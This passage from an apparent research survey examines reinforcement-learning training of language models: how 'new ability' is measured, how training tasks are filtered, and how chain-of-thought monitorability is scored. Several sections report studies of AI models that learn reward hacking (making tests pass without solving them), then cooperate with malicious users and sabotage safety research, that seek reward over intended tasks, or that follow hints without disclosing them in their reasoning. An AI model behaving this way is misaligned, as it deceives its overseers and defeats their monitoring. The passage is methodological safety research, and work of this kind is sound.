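If luck makes some problems look newly solved, it should make others look newly lost. Shan Yang uses this to correct the count. A model leaves a problem unsolved if it finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Yang then defines reach as

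reach = (trained model's total score on problems the base left unsolved − base model's total score on problems the trained model left unsolved) / number of problems

where a model's score on a problem is the share of its eight attempts that are right. An untrained copy of the base model would have an average reach of zero, because lucky wins would be equally common in both directions.

Across 18 of Yang's pairs of models, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained models solved 128 physics problems that their base models had got wrong eight times, and the base models solved 153 that the trained models had got wrong eight times. Without the second count, the first would look like 128 new abilities.

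Yang then checked 144 of the trained models' apparent wins. For 121 of them, the base models got 56 more attempts and solved 87. Yang generated new solutions to the other 34 and read them:

| Result of the check | Number of wins |
|---|---|
| Base model solved the problem in 56 more attempts | 87 |
| Win did not recur in the new solutions | 22 |
| Answers differed only in form | 9 |
| Trained model got physics right that the base model got wrong | 3 |

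Reading the remaining 23 wins, without giving the base models more attempts, revealed two more real ones. That made 5 of the 144 wins real, or 3.5 percent.

In 18 of the 121 wins, the trained model solved the problem in at least four of its eight attempts, and the base model eventually solved 12 of those 18 problems. Going from one success in dozens of attempts to one in two is very useful in practice, but by Yang's demanding standard it counts as greater reliability rather than new ability.

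The solutions also suggest that the models differ less than their scores do. Language models compared 143 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong, without being told which model had written which. They reported a step missing from the base model's solution in 80 pairs and from the trained model's in 71. Yang checked a random sample of these claims and confirmed fewer than half for each model. Ten of the confirmed steps were in the trained model's solution but missing from the base model's, and nine of those ten appeared in the base model's other attempts at the same problem.

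### Testing on problems the filter had removed

Yang's 300 physics problems came from a set limited to problems that another reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, solved at least sometimes. Yang notes that filtering problems by a base model's results limits how much new ability a test can detect. In the extreme case, if the base model solves every test problem in the pilot, training cannot produce any newly solved problems.

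Yang therefore repeated the test on 671 problems that had not passed through the filter, including 471 harder ones. Reach ranged from −0.6 to +1.8 points across 20 pairs of models. It was clearly above zero for seven pairs and clearly below zero for one.

Extra attempts again removed many of the apparent wins, but some of the difference remained. Yang gave both models in 19 of the pairs 24 more attempts at most of the disputed problems. The trained models repeated 162 of their wins, solving the problem again while the base model still failed, and the base models repeated 70 of theirs. The net difference is 92, or about five problems per pair. The trained models therefore solved a few problems that their base models failed to solve in 32 attempts.

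QuestA and KnowRL had the highest reach, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. Their developers had put partial solutions or hints into the training prompts. Yang had a language model check the 19 problems that these two models solved in at least half their attempts and that their base model never solved, and 13 passed. The hints may explain the advantage, but both models also trained on the same problems, which may matter more.

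Yang trained a model with 8 billion parameters on physics and supplied the missing setup of hard problems in several ways, including hints and a teacher's full derivations. None of the methods Yang could evaluate clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems, and using the teacher's derivations scored 5 points lower. The runs lasted at most 60 updates and most methods were run only once, so the results do not rule out the larger gains that Cai and colleagues report from teaching over several rounds.

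Reach excludes any problem on which the base model ran out of tokens in even one of its eight attempts, because that problem cannot count as unsolved. This matters most for ProRL's second version at its training limit of 8,000 tokens. Counting problems the base model never solved but did not always finish would raise ProRL's reach on the 300 physics problems from about zero to 6.7 points. With 64,000 tokens, the base models of ProRL and two similar models solved 37 of the 84 problems in this group that the trained models had solved. Part of the 6.7 points therefore comes from the token limit, but what explains the rest is unclear.

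### Confidence bands for the whole curve

The claim that the base model overtakes the trained model at large k also has statistical problems. Researchers usually plot pass@k for both models and look for where the curves cross. The scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so one unlucky set of problems can lower the scores across a whole range of k. Separate error bars at each k do not account for this dependence.

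Chen Yang instead calculates the difference between the two models on each problem and puts a single 95 percent confidence band around the whole difference curve. To find the band's width, Yang gives each problem a random weight, uses that weight at every k, and recalculates the curve. Repeating this 4,000 times shows how far the curve can move by chance. Yang treats a crossing as established only if the whole band lies above zero at some smaller k and below zero at some larger one.

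Few of the crossings that Yang re-examined passed this test at the usual token limits. Four of the nine models came from Yue and colleagues' study. Their curves all visibly crossed those of their base models, but only one met the criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. The test on 1,060 competition problems at 32,000 tokens, with 128 attempts at each, gave clearer results:

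| Trained model | Parameters | Difference at 1 attempt, in points | Difference at 128 attempts, in points | Where the base model first overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 attempts |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 attempts |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No established loss |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No established loss |

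The ProRL result is evidence against a general expansion of the problems a model can solve, since there was a loss on competition mathematics despite long training. It does not settle the developers' claim about tasks where the base model starts weakest, because neither Chen Yang nor Shan Yang tested the logic puzzles that ProRL's training also included.

Chen Yang also trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest 700. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning began to solve fewer problems than the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer, but the uncertainty bands for those differences included zero. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions solved more problems than the base model throughout, and 24 more at 4,096 attempts, with an uncertainty band above zero. This agrees with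 Yue and colleagues' finding that outside solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The training runs were short, at 100 to 132 updates.

### Equally hard problems can change in opposite directions

Chen Yang found that training can have opposite effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Sharpening suggests a simpler pattern, in which training helps with problems the base model solves fairly often and hurts on those it rarely solves.

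Luck in the trained model's attempts does not explain the difference. When Yang split those attempts into two halves of 64, the model solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solved the second problem. This pair was not an isolated case. If success before training determined success after it, about 5 percent of the 1,060 problems would fall outside the range expected from noise, but 38 percent did.

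These two problems show how average performance can improve while the number of solvable problems falls. Their average success rate rose from 11 to 41 percent after training, but with 128 attempts at each, the base model solved both and the trained model solved only one.

Of the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR never solved 33 that the base model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the base model had not. ProRL lost 33 and gained 11. Among models whose curves crossed their base models' curves, the lost problems made up about 2 to 3 percent of the test. Removing them eliminated every crossing, but removing the same number of the hardest problems the base model had solved generally did not. The trained models improved on hard problems on average, so the base model's lead at large k comes from a small group of lost problems.

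Some of these losses may be due to chance. The base model had solved about half of the problems DeepScaleR lost, and a third of those ProRL lost, only once each in 128 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 will fail 128 times in a row 37 percent of the time, so the base model would also have "lost" some of these problems if it were tested again. The net losses of 21 and 22 problems are more reliable, because chance produces apparent gains as well as apparent losses.

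But many of the losses are real. In an earlier test at 16,000 tokens, ProRL lost 22 problems, and it still failed 13 of them after 4,352 attempts at each. It usually finished its work and repeated the same wrong answer. For nine of these problems, Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model. The first 128 tokens never helped, and even 4,096 tokens led to the right answer in only 17 percent of attempts.

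### Why more problems help more than more attempts

At the largest k a study measures, the gap between two models is simply the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the size of the test. The evidence therefore often rests on a few dozen problems. Chen Yang divides the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the gap = (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems) / number of problems

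Extra attempts at each problem reduce only the sampling noise. Extra problems reduce both parts.

Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 problems, a trained model fails 20 that the base model solved and solves 10 that the base model failed. The net loss of 10 problems has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5, so it could easily be chance. At the same rates, the model would lose 80 and gain 40 on a test of 4,000 similar problems. That net loss of 40 would have a standard error of about 11, which is strong evidence of a real loss. More attempts at the original 1,000 problems would show more reliably which ones the model had lost, but the result would still depend on about 30 problems.

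Chen Yang's simulations of DeepScaleR also show that, with a fixed budget of about a million attempts, a test is more likely to detect the loss if it uses more problems and fewer attempts per problem. At a 1 percent significance threshold, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem for each model would detect the loss 88 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a test with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts.

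Each problem still needs at least as many attempts as the largest k in the claim. In 256 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes. In 4,096 attempts, the first would almost certainly produce a success and the second probably would not. When Yang used the first 256 attempts to predict results at 4,096, the best estimate had the wrong sign for one of the reinforcement learning models and for the fine-tuned model.

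### How to support a claim of new ability

A study first has to define a new ability numerically. For example, it might require a success rate below 1 percent before training and above 20 percent afterwards, with a stated token limit and sampling settings. The test set should be large and not filtered by whether the base model solved the problems.

A pilot study can produce two lists of candidates, the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only the base model solved. Both models then need to make new attempts at every problem on both lists. Each model should have a prompt that suits it and enough tokens to finish.

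To show at a 5 percent error rate that the base model's success rate on a problem is below 1 percent, a study needs about 300 new attempts, all of which must fail. If the study makes this claim about each of 50 problems, it needs to divide the 5 percent error rate among them, which raises the requirement to about 690 failed attempts per problem. Claims about the total across problems need fewer attempts per problem, provided that the study reports gains and losses together, with a paired confidence interval and the same counts for a copy of the base model that received no further training.

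Someone should then read the trained model's answers to the remaining problems that only it solved, to rule out lucky guesses and differences in answer format. If the training included a teacher's solutions, the study also needs a comparison model that learned from those solutions without reinforcement learning. The results should cover every training run, including those that didn't improve the model. Even then, a statement such as "the base model failed 690 times at this token limit" describes the evidence more precisely than "the base model could not solve the problem".

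## Choosing the tasks to train on

Filtering the training tasks changes the resulting model, so the filter is part of the treatment, like the reward or the number of training steps. A fair test measures the effect of the whole recipe, which may differ from the effect of the same algorithm with other training tasks.

A filter can also determine which training method performs better. For example, the training rule in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, so it is unlikely to outperform other methods if a filter has already removed those problems.

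### Why some tasks give no training signal

Many of these studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. The model makes a group of G attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

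If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failed attempt about −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. For a task with success rate p, the probability of this is

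1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 95 percent of the time is as likely to produce a useless group as one it solves 5 percent of the time. This explains the common rule of keeping problems with success rates between 20 and 80 percent. With eight attempts, each such problem produces a useful group at least 83 percent of the time.

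Even without a filter, problems of medium difficulty have more influence on training. Suppose a model has a success rate of 5 percent on half the tasks in a pool and 50 percent on the other half. With eight attempts per task, only about a quarter of the useful groups, those with both successes and failures, will come from the harder half.

### Filters in published recipes

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open reinforcement learning system that filters tasks during training. It samples attempts at extra tasks, discards every task on which the attempts all succeeded or all failed, and continues until the batch is full. With this filter, called dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance faster.

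The discarded attempts still use compute. If half the groups are useless, filling a batch takes twice as many attempts, so comparing filtered and unfiltered training after the same number of updates favours filtered training. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because the longest attempts usually determine how long each batch takes.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems, and proposes giving harder problems more attempts. This could help because, as the table shows, a problem with a 1 percent success rate gives a useful group 8 percent of the time with eight attempts but 47 percent of the time with 64. The bias comes from giving every problem the same number of attempts, not from discarding the useless groups, which would have contributed nothing to the comparison of rewards anyway.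 *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems, which cannot help when every attempt fails.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a filter that needs less compute. After each pass through their mathematics problems, they dropped those the model had solved every time or never. Each dropped hard problem had a 10 percent chance of returning, because the model might have since learned to solve it, and each dropped easy problem had a 1 percent chance, in case the model had forgotten how. About 90 percent of the training samples then gave a useful signal.

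Before training, they had already excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, proofs, and questions that had several parts, were not in English or referred to figures. They also removed problems that an earlier 7-billion-parameter model solved at least 75 percent of the time. This reduced the set from 49,000 problems to 14,000, although the paper elsewhere gives the final number as 18,000.

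Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, filtered the problems in their dataset, Guru, which covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, predicting what programs do, and reading tables. They had a weak and a strong model attempt each problem 16 times. They dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times because these were too easy, and problems that the strong model never solved because these might be faulty. They also dropped problems that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, because the stored answers to these were often wrong.

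Chance can also trigger that last rule. If both models have a true success rate of 50 percent on a problem, the weak model will score higher 43 percent of the time. The rule therefore removes many sound problems on which the two models are equally good, along with the problems that have wrong answers.

For science, where the grading was less reliable, Cheng and colleagues required the strong model's success rate to be at least 50 points higher than the weak model's. Difficulty filtering removed 89 percent of the science problems but only 24 percent of the programming problems. In all, it cut the dataset from about 210,000 problems to 92,000.

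### Tasks the base model never solves

Dropping unsolved tasks can matter, even though GRPO cannot learn from a task the model never solves, because the model can learn to solve such tasks by training on easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a central point, and has to find the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. Their base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved a version with ten branches of ten points each.

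The researchers trained the model on this large version of the puzzle with four reinforcement learning methods, and all four failed, even though three of them add features meant to help when rewards are scarce. The researchers then made half of the training puzzles a smaller version, with five branches of five points each, and changed nothing else. The model learned to solve the large puzzles as well.

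The easier puzzles had to require the same method as the hard ones. When the easier puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look up a single connection instead of searching. Training on all the sizes together worked, so researchers do not have to know in advance which size will help.

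A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65 percent of the large ones, and one trained on both sizes solved about 85 percent. A training set with every unsolved task filtered out would therefore still have taught most of the skill, whereas training only on the unsolved tasks would have suggested that reinforcement learning could not teach it. The experiment used one small model and an artificial puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

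### Comparing filtered and unfiltered training

Cheng and colleagues tested their difficulty filter by training a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on the filtered mathematics problems and, separately, on the unfiltered ones. The table shows each model's best score, in percent, on each test during training.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
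| AMC (mathematics competition) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (easier programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (easier table questions) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder table questions) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

The filter would have looked helpful in a study that tested only mathematics and harmful in one that tested only HumanEval. The HumanEval loss is about 15 of 164 problems, and the smaller differences could easily be noise. Taking the best score from each run also makes both models look somewhat better than they were. The comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the filter also removed problems with suspected wrong answers. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from cleaner data.

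The choice of training problems may also affect whether the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argue that ordinary training mostly reinforces solutions to problems the base model already solves often, and that this makes correct solutions to other problems less likely. Their alternative trains only on problems that the model gets wrong with sampling randomness switched off. They tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, the benchmark with many physics problems:

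| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| Trained with GRPO | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| Trained on failed problems | 30.4% | 71.7% |

The GRPO result alone would suggest that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, while the alternative method's result would suggest that it widens that range. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the alternative scored 68.8 percent at 256 attempts, still below the base model's 70.7 percent. Besides its filter, the method adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's own solutions, which could explain some or all of the benefit. Separate runs with only the filter and only the penalty would show how much each contributes.

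Results also depend on the subject. With 64 or more attempts at AIME problems, the base model caught up with the 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all of Guru. On a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining, the trained model still did better. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from other subjects, but scores in logic, program prediction and table reading improved little unless the models trained on problems from those subjects. A study limited to mathematics and programming would therefore probably overestimate how well training carries over to other subjects.

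### Monitorability and the choice of subject

RLVR rewards correct answers and sometimes the right format, but not reasoning that reveals what influenced the answer. Researchers have still seen monitorability improve early in training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested whether this improvement depends on the training tasks.

The study used two models that already wrote long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It trained separate copies of each on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 programming problems, 3,600 science problems or 5,000 instruction-following tasks. In the instruction-following tasks, a program checks whether a response obeys requirements such as a word limit. Other copies trained on all four kinds of task, or on all except instruction following. Each run lasted 800 steps, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt.

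To score monitorability, they added misleading hints to test questions and had another language model judge from the written reasoning whether each hint had influenced the answer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the influence is easier to detect. The table gives average gains for the two models on science, programming, medical and general-knowledge questions.

| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
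|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

A study that trained only on mathematics would have reported an early gain in monitorability and then a slight decline, while one that trained on all four subjects would have reported continued improvement. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions, but considerably on programming questions and in a test where the prompt gives the model a reason to withhold information.

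The contrast between early and late training is probably exaggerated. The early gain ends at the highest score from the first 300 steps, which is likely to include some luck, and the later gain starts from that score. This affects every row, so it does not explain the differences between subjects.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that instruction-following data is especially helpful. Adding it to the other three subjects raised the peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the DeepSeek model, with the same number of training steps. Training on it after the other subjects raised the peaks further, to 0.64 and 0.57, although those runs had 1,200 steps instead of 800. But the DeepSeek model reached only 0.39 when it trained on instruction following alone, below the 0.42 it reached with the other three subjects. For that model, the benefit seems to depend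 on combining instruction following with other tasks.

Better reasoning correlated with better monitorability on some subjects and worse monitorability on others, and the correlation differed between the models. Training on instruction following alone made the DeepSeek model worse at its tasks.

### Monitorability after hard problems and long responses

Xiong and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model for 400 steps with different token limits and mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Their easy problems had 8 to 16 correct answers in 16 attempts, their hard ones had 1 to 8, and the medium set was a mixture. The table gives monitorability scores after training.

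| Test subject | Easy, 4,096 tokens | Medium, 4,096 tokens | Hard, 4,096 tokens | Medium, 6,144 tokens | Medium, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Programming | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Science | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

All five versions started from the same model, so a difference between two versions' monitorability scores is also a difference in how much training improved monitorability. Training on hard problems improved it by far the least. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 8,192 also reduced the improvement, even though it slightly raised the model's task scores. Researchers who want to improve reasoning often choose hard problems and long responses, so their studies may find less improvement in monitorability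 than studies with easier problems and shorter responses.

The researchers suggest that success on the hard problems was too rare for training to make the model's reasoning more consistent. In their other experiments, models whose responses were less random usually had higher monitorability scores. But difficulty alone should not have made the training signal that scarce. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average, about 64 percent of groups of 16 attempts still include a success that training can use.

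The token limit may explain the discrepancy. Xiong and colleagues took their difficulty ratings from statistics published with the training problems, and those ratings probably came from tests that allowed attempts much longer than 4,096 tokens. If so, the model ran out of tokens on many hard problems, and part of the apparent effect of difficulty came from the limit. Training on the hard problems with a higher limit would test this.

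### Training only on answerable questions

When every training question has an answer, training discourages the model from declining to answer, because declining always earns a reward of 0 while even a poor guess sometimes earns 1.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. Standard reinforcement finetuning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80 percent. Making such problems 10 percent of the training set reversed much of this drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit carried over to factual questions.

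Both versions used reinforcement learning but trained on different tasks, so the comparison suggests most of the damage came from leaving out unanswerable questions. Zouak and colleagues saw a similar problem with another kind of training. Fine-tuning on false mathematical statements left their model unable to recognise true ones.

A small share of unanswerable questions can change which response earns more reward. Suppose that 30 percent of the training questions of a certain type are unanswerable, and that the model is right 10 percent of the time when it tries to answer questions of that type. If a correct response earns 1, any other response earns 0, and declining is correct only for the unanswerable questions, then always declining earns 0.3 on average and always answering earns 0.1. Answering still earns more on types of question that the model usually gets right.

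This reward teaches the model to recognise faulty questions. It does not directly teach the model to say that a sound question is too hard, because declining a sound question still gets a reward of 0. A study of honesty after such training should test the two kinds of question separately.

### Environments chosen because a model can game them

Safety researchers sometimes choose training tasks for the behaviour those tasks might produce. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, concentrating on tasks they knew were open to cheating.

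The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Choosing tasks that allowed cheating made sense for studying its consequences, since they can't be observed in a model that never cheats. But because the tasks were chosen this way and the model was given information about how to cheat, the study can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. Such an estimate would require a representative sample of training tasks and a model without the extra information.

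Ordinary tasks can also reward the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that a badly written summary can earn full reward on an instruction-following task if it stays within the word limit. In their early experiments, rewarding only compliance with such rules lowered the model's scores on a test of human preferences. For some models, they fixed this by adding a score for overall quality to the reward.

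Developers can also choose tasks to encourage good behaviour. OpenAI reported that training on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment tests, but it did not disclose the scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own scenarios and reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their scenarios were not good enough to teach those models much, and that the newer models had less room to improve. The finding therefore depends on how well the tasks suit the model, as it does with mathematics problems.

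### How varied training favours some traits

Training tasks also determine which of a model's existing habits earn reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO:

change in log-weight per batch = learning constant × share of attempts with the behaviour × average advantage of those attempts

The log-weight measures how strongly the model favours the behaviour. A common behaviour with a small advantage can therefore spread as quickly as a rare one with a large advantage. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning predicted its later frequency better when combined with its advantage under the reward.

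*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked interpretable features of the internal activity of a model trained on GSM8K. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it increased or decreased. The illustration covers only three features, but it suggests how filtering tasks could alter traits that nobody intended to train. Removing the tasks on which a habit helps changes that habit's correlation with reward.

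The variety of tasks may matter as well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one trait, reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

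One possible reason is that a habit useful in only one environment gets less training when there are many environments. Suppose that before training, such a habit appears in 10 percent of attempts, and a general strategy that earns the same reward in every environment appears in 1 percent. Suppose also that the full training budget makes a rewarded behaviour 50 times more frequent relative to unrewarded ones. With a single environment, the habit ends up in 78 percent of attempts and the general strategy in 8 percent.

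Suppose the same budget covers ten environments, each with its own local habit. Each habit gets a tenth of the training, which multiplies its weight by only about 1.5, while the general strategy's weight still grows by the full factor of 50. In each environment, the local habit ends up in 10 percent of attempts and the general strategy in 33 percent. This assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training.

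In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. A study that trains on a narrow set of tasks could therefore miss a trait that would appear in broader training.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In an earlier study, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and another authority favored different behavior. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The failed replication doesn't refute the hypothesis about variety, because the two models differ in many other ways. Testing the hypothesis would require training some copies of one model on a narrow set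 of tasks and others on a broad set, with the same amount of compute.

### Whether filtered sets mirror real practice

Researchers who train on filtered tasks can reply that filtering makes their studies more realistic, because commercial developers filter tasks too. This is a good defence of a claim about a particular training recipe, since a developer who plans to drop every problem that the model always or never solves will learn more from a study that does the same.

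The defence is weaker for claims about reinforcement learning in general, because there is no standard way to filter training problems. Cheng and colleagues permanently removed problems that a strong model never solved, while Wang and colleagues let some unsolved problems return. Wang's team also dropped problems that an earlier model solved at least 75 percent of the time. A similar cut-off would remove many of the easy problems that gave the highest monitorability in Xiong's experiment.

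Commercial training also has several stages. Wang and colleagues trained first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. A study that trains only on mathematics resembles only one of these stages, even if it filters tasks in the same way. The other stages can change the result. Instruction-following training raised scores on one test of that skill by 15 to 18 points but slightly lowered some reasoning scores. Later stages restored most of those scores. Xiong's results suggest that instruction-following training could also affect monitorability.

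To measure the effect of a filter, researchers can train the same base model with and without it and test both versions on the same broad set of tasks. Because the filter can change both the content of the tasks and the number of useful groups, they also need to separate these two effects. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) proposes doing this in its own experiments by giving both versions the same number of problems with mixed rewards. If the difference between the versions disappears, it probably came from the amount of training signal. If it remains, the content of the tasks probably matters. A claim about reinforcement learning in general should also hold across training sets that differ in subject and difficulty, with the result for each set reported separately.

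## Measuring honesty and monitorability only where a behaviour occurs

Studies of honesty often measure a behaviour in only some cases. For example, they measure how often a model admits to using a hint when the hint changed its answer, or how often it gives a stereotyped answer among the questions it answered. Training can change which cases count, so the rates before and after training are hard to compare.

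### Less disclosure, but less to disclose

Suppose researchers give a model 100 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They record whether the model follows the hint and whether it mentions the hint in its written reasoning.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint and mentioned it | 20 | 3 |
| Followed the hint without mentioning it | 20 | 7 |
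| Did not follow the hint | 60 | 90 |
| Disclosure among followed hints | 50% | 30% |
| Undisclosed hint-following among all questions | 20% | 7% |

After training, the number of answers that the model changed because of a hint without disclosing it fell by about two thirds. Yet a reader who saw only the disclosure rate would conclude that training had made the model less honest.

The drop from 50 to 30 percent doesn't even show that the model became less open on any particular question. Suppose the 10 questions where the trained model follows the hint are among the 40 where the base model did, and the base model mentioned the hint on 3 of those 10 and 17 of the other 30. Training then stopped the model from following the hint on those 30 questions and left the number of mentions on the remaining 10 unchanged, so the whole drop comes from the change in which questions are counted.

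Someone who reads the reasoning to catch hidden influences may instead care how often a hint changed the answer when the reasoning does not mention it. If the models mention hints only when they follow them, the base model omits the hint on 80 questions and followed it on 20 of those (25 percent), while the trained model omits it on 97 and followed it on 7 (7 percent). When the reasoning omits the hint, the hint is therefore less likely to have changed the trained model's answer than the base model's, despite the trained model's lower disclosure rate.

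The disclosure rate still matters because the trained model might follow many hints if users later gave it more persuasive ones, and it would be worrying if it disclosed only 30 percent of those it followed. But that estimate comes from the few hints that still worked, and the model could reason differently when given more persuasive ones.

### Sorting cases by what both models would do

Frangakis and Rubin gave the formal account of this problem in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002). They sort cases by what would happen both with and without the treatment, instead of by what happened after it. Applied to hints, this gives four groups:

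| Base model | Trained model | Can training change disclosure here? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | Follows the hint | Yes |
| Follows the hint | Ignores it | No, the trained model has nothing to disclose |
| Ignores it | Follows the hint | No, the base model had nothing to disclose |
| Ignores it | Ignores it | No, neither model has anything to disclose |

Each group is defined by how both models behave on a question, so training cannot move a question from one group to another. An effect on disclosure is well defined only for questions on which both models follow the hint. The usual comparison also counts, for each model, the questions on which only that model follows the hint.

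In medicine, researchers can rarely tell which group a patient belongs to, because the same patient can't be observed both with and without the treatment. Researchers studying language models have an advantage because they can run both models on every question. But if they publish only the totals, readers can only calculate limits.

In the worked example, if training never makes the model follow a hint it used to resist, the 10 questions that remain are all among the base model's 40. The base model mentioned the hint on 20 of those 40, so it may have mentioned it on all of the remaining 10 or on none. Training could therefore have lowered disclosure on those 10 by as much as 70 points or raised it by as much as 30. The range is much narrower when few questions leave the group. If the trained model still followed 36 of the 40 hints, the base model's disclosure rate on those 36 would have to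 be between 44 and 56 percent.

### A Korean model that answered more often

Even training unrelated to honesty can change what is in the group. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a plainer style. The base model used bullet points in 97 percent of its responses. After training on 519 restyled answers, the model used them in fewer than 1 percent, and its typical response was two sentences long.

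Han then tested the models on 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. These questions ask about people in a situation without giving enough information to decide, so the correct response is "unknown". A model can give a stereotyped answer only if it answers at all:

stereotyped answers per question = answer rate × stereotyped share of answers

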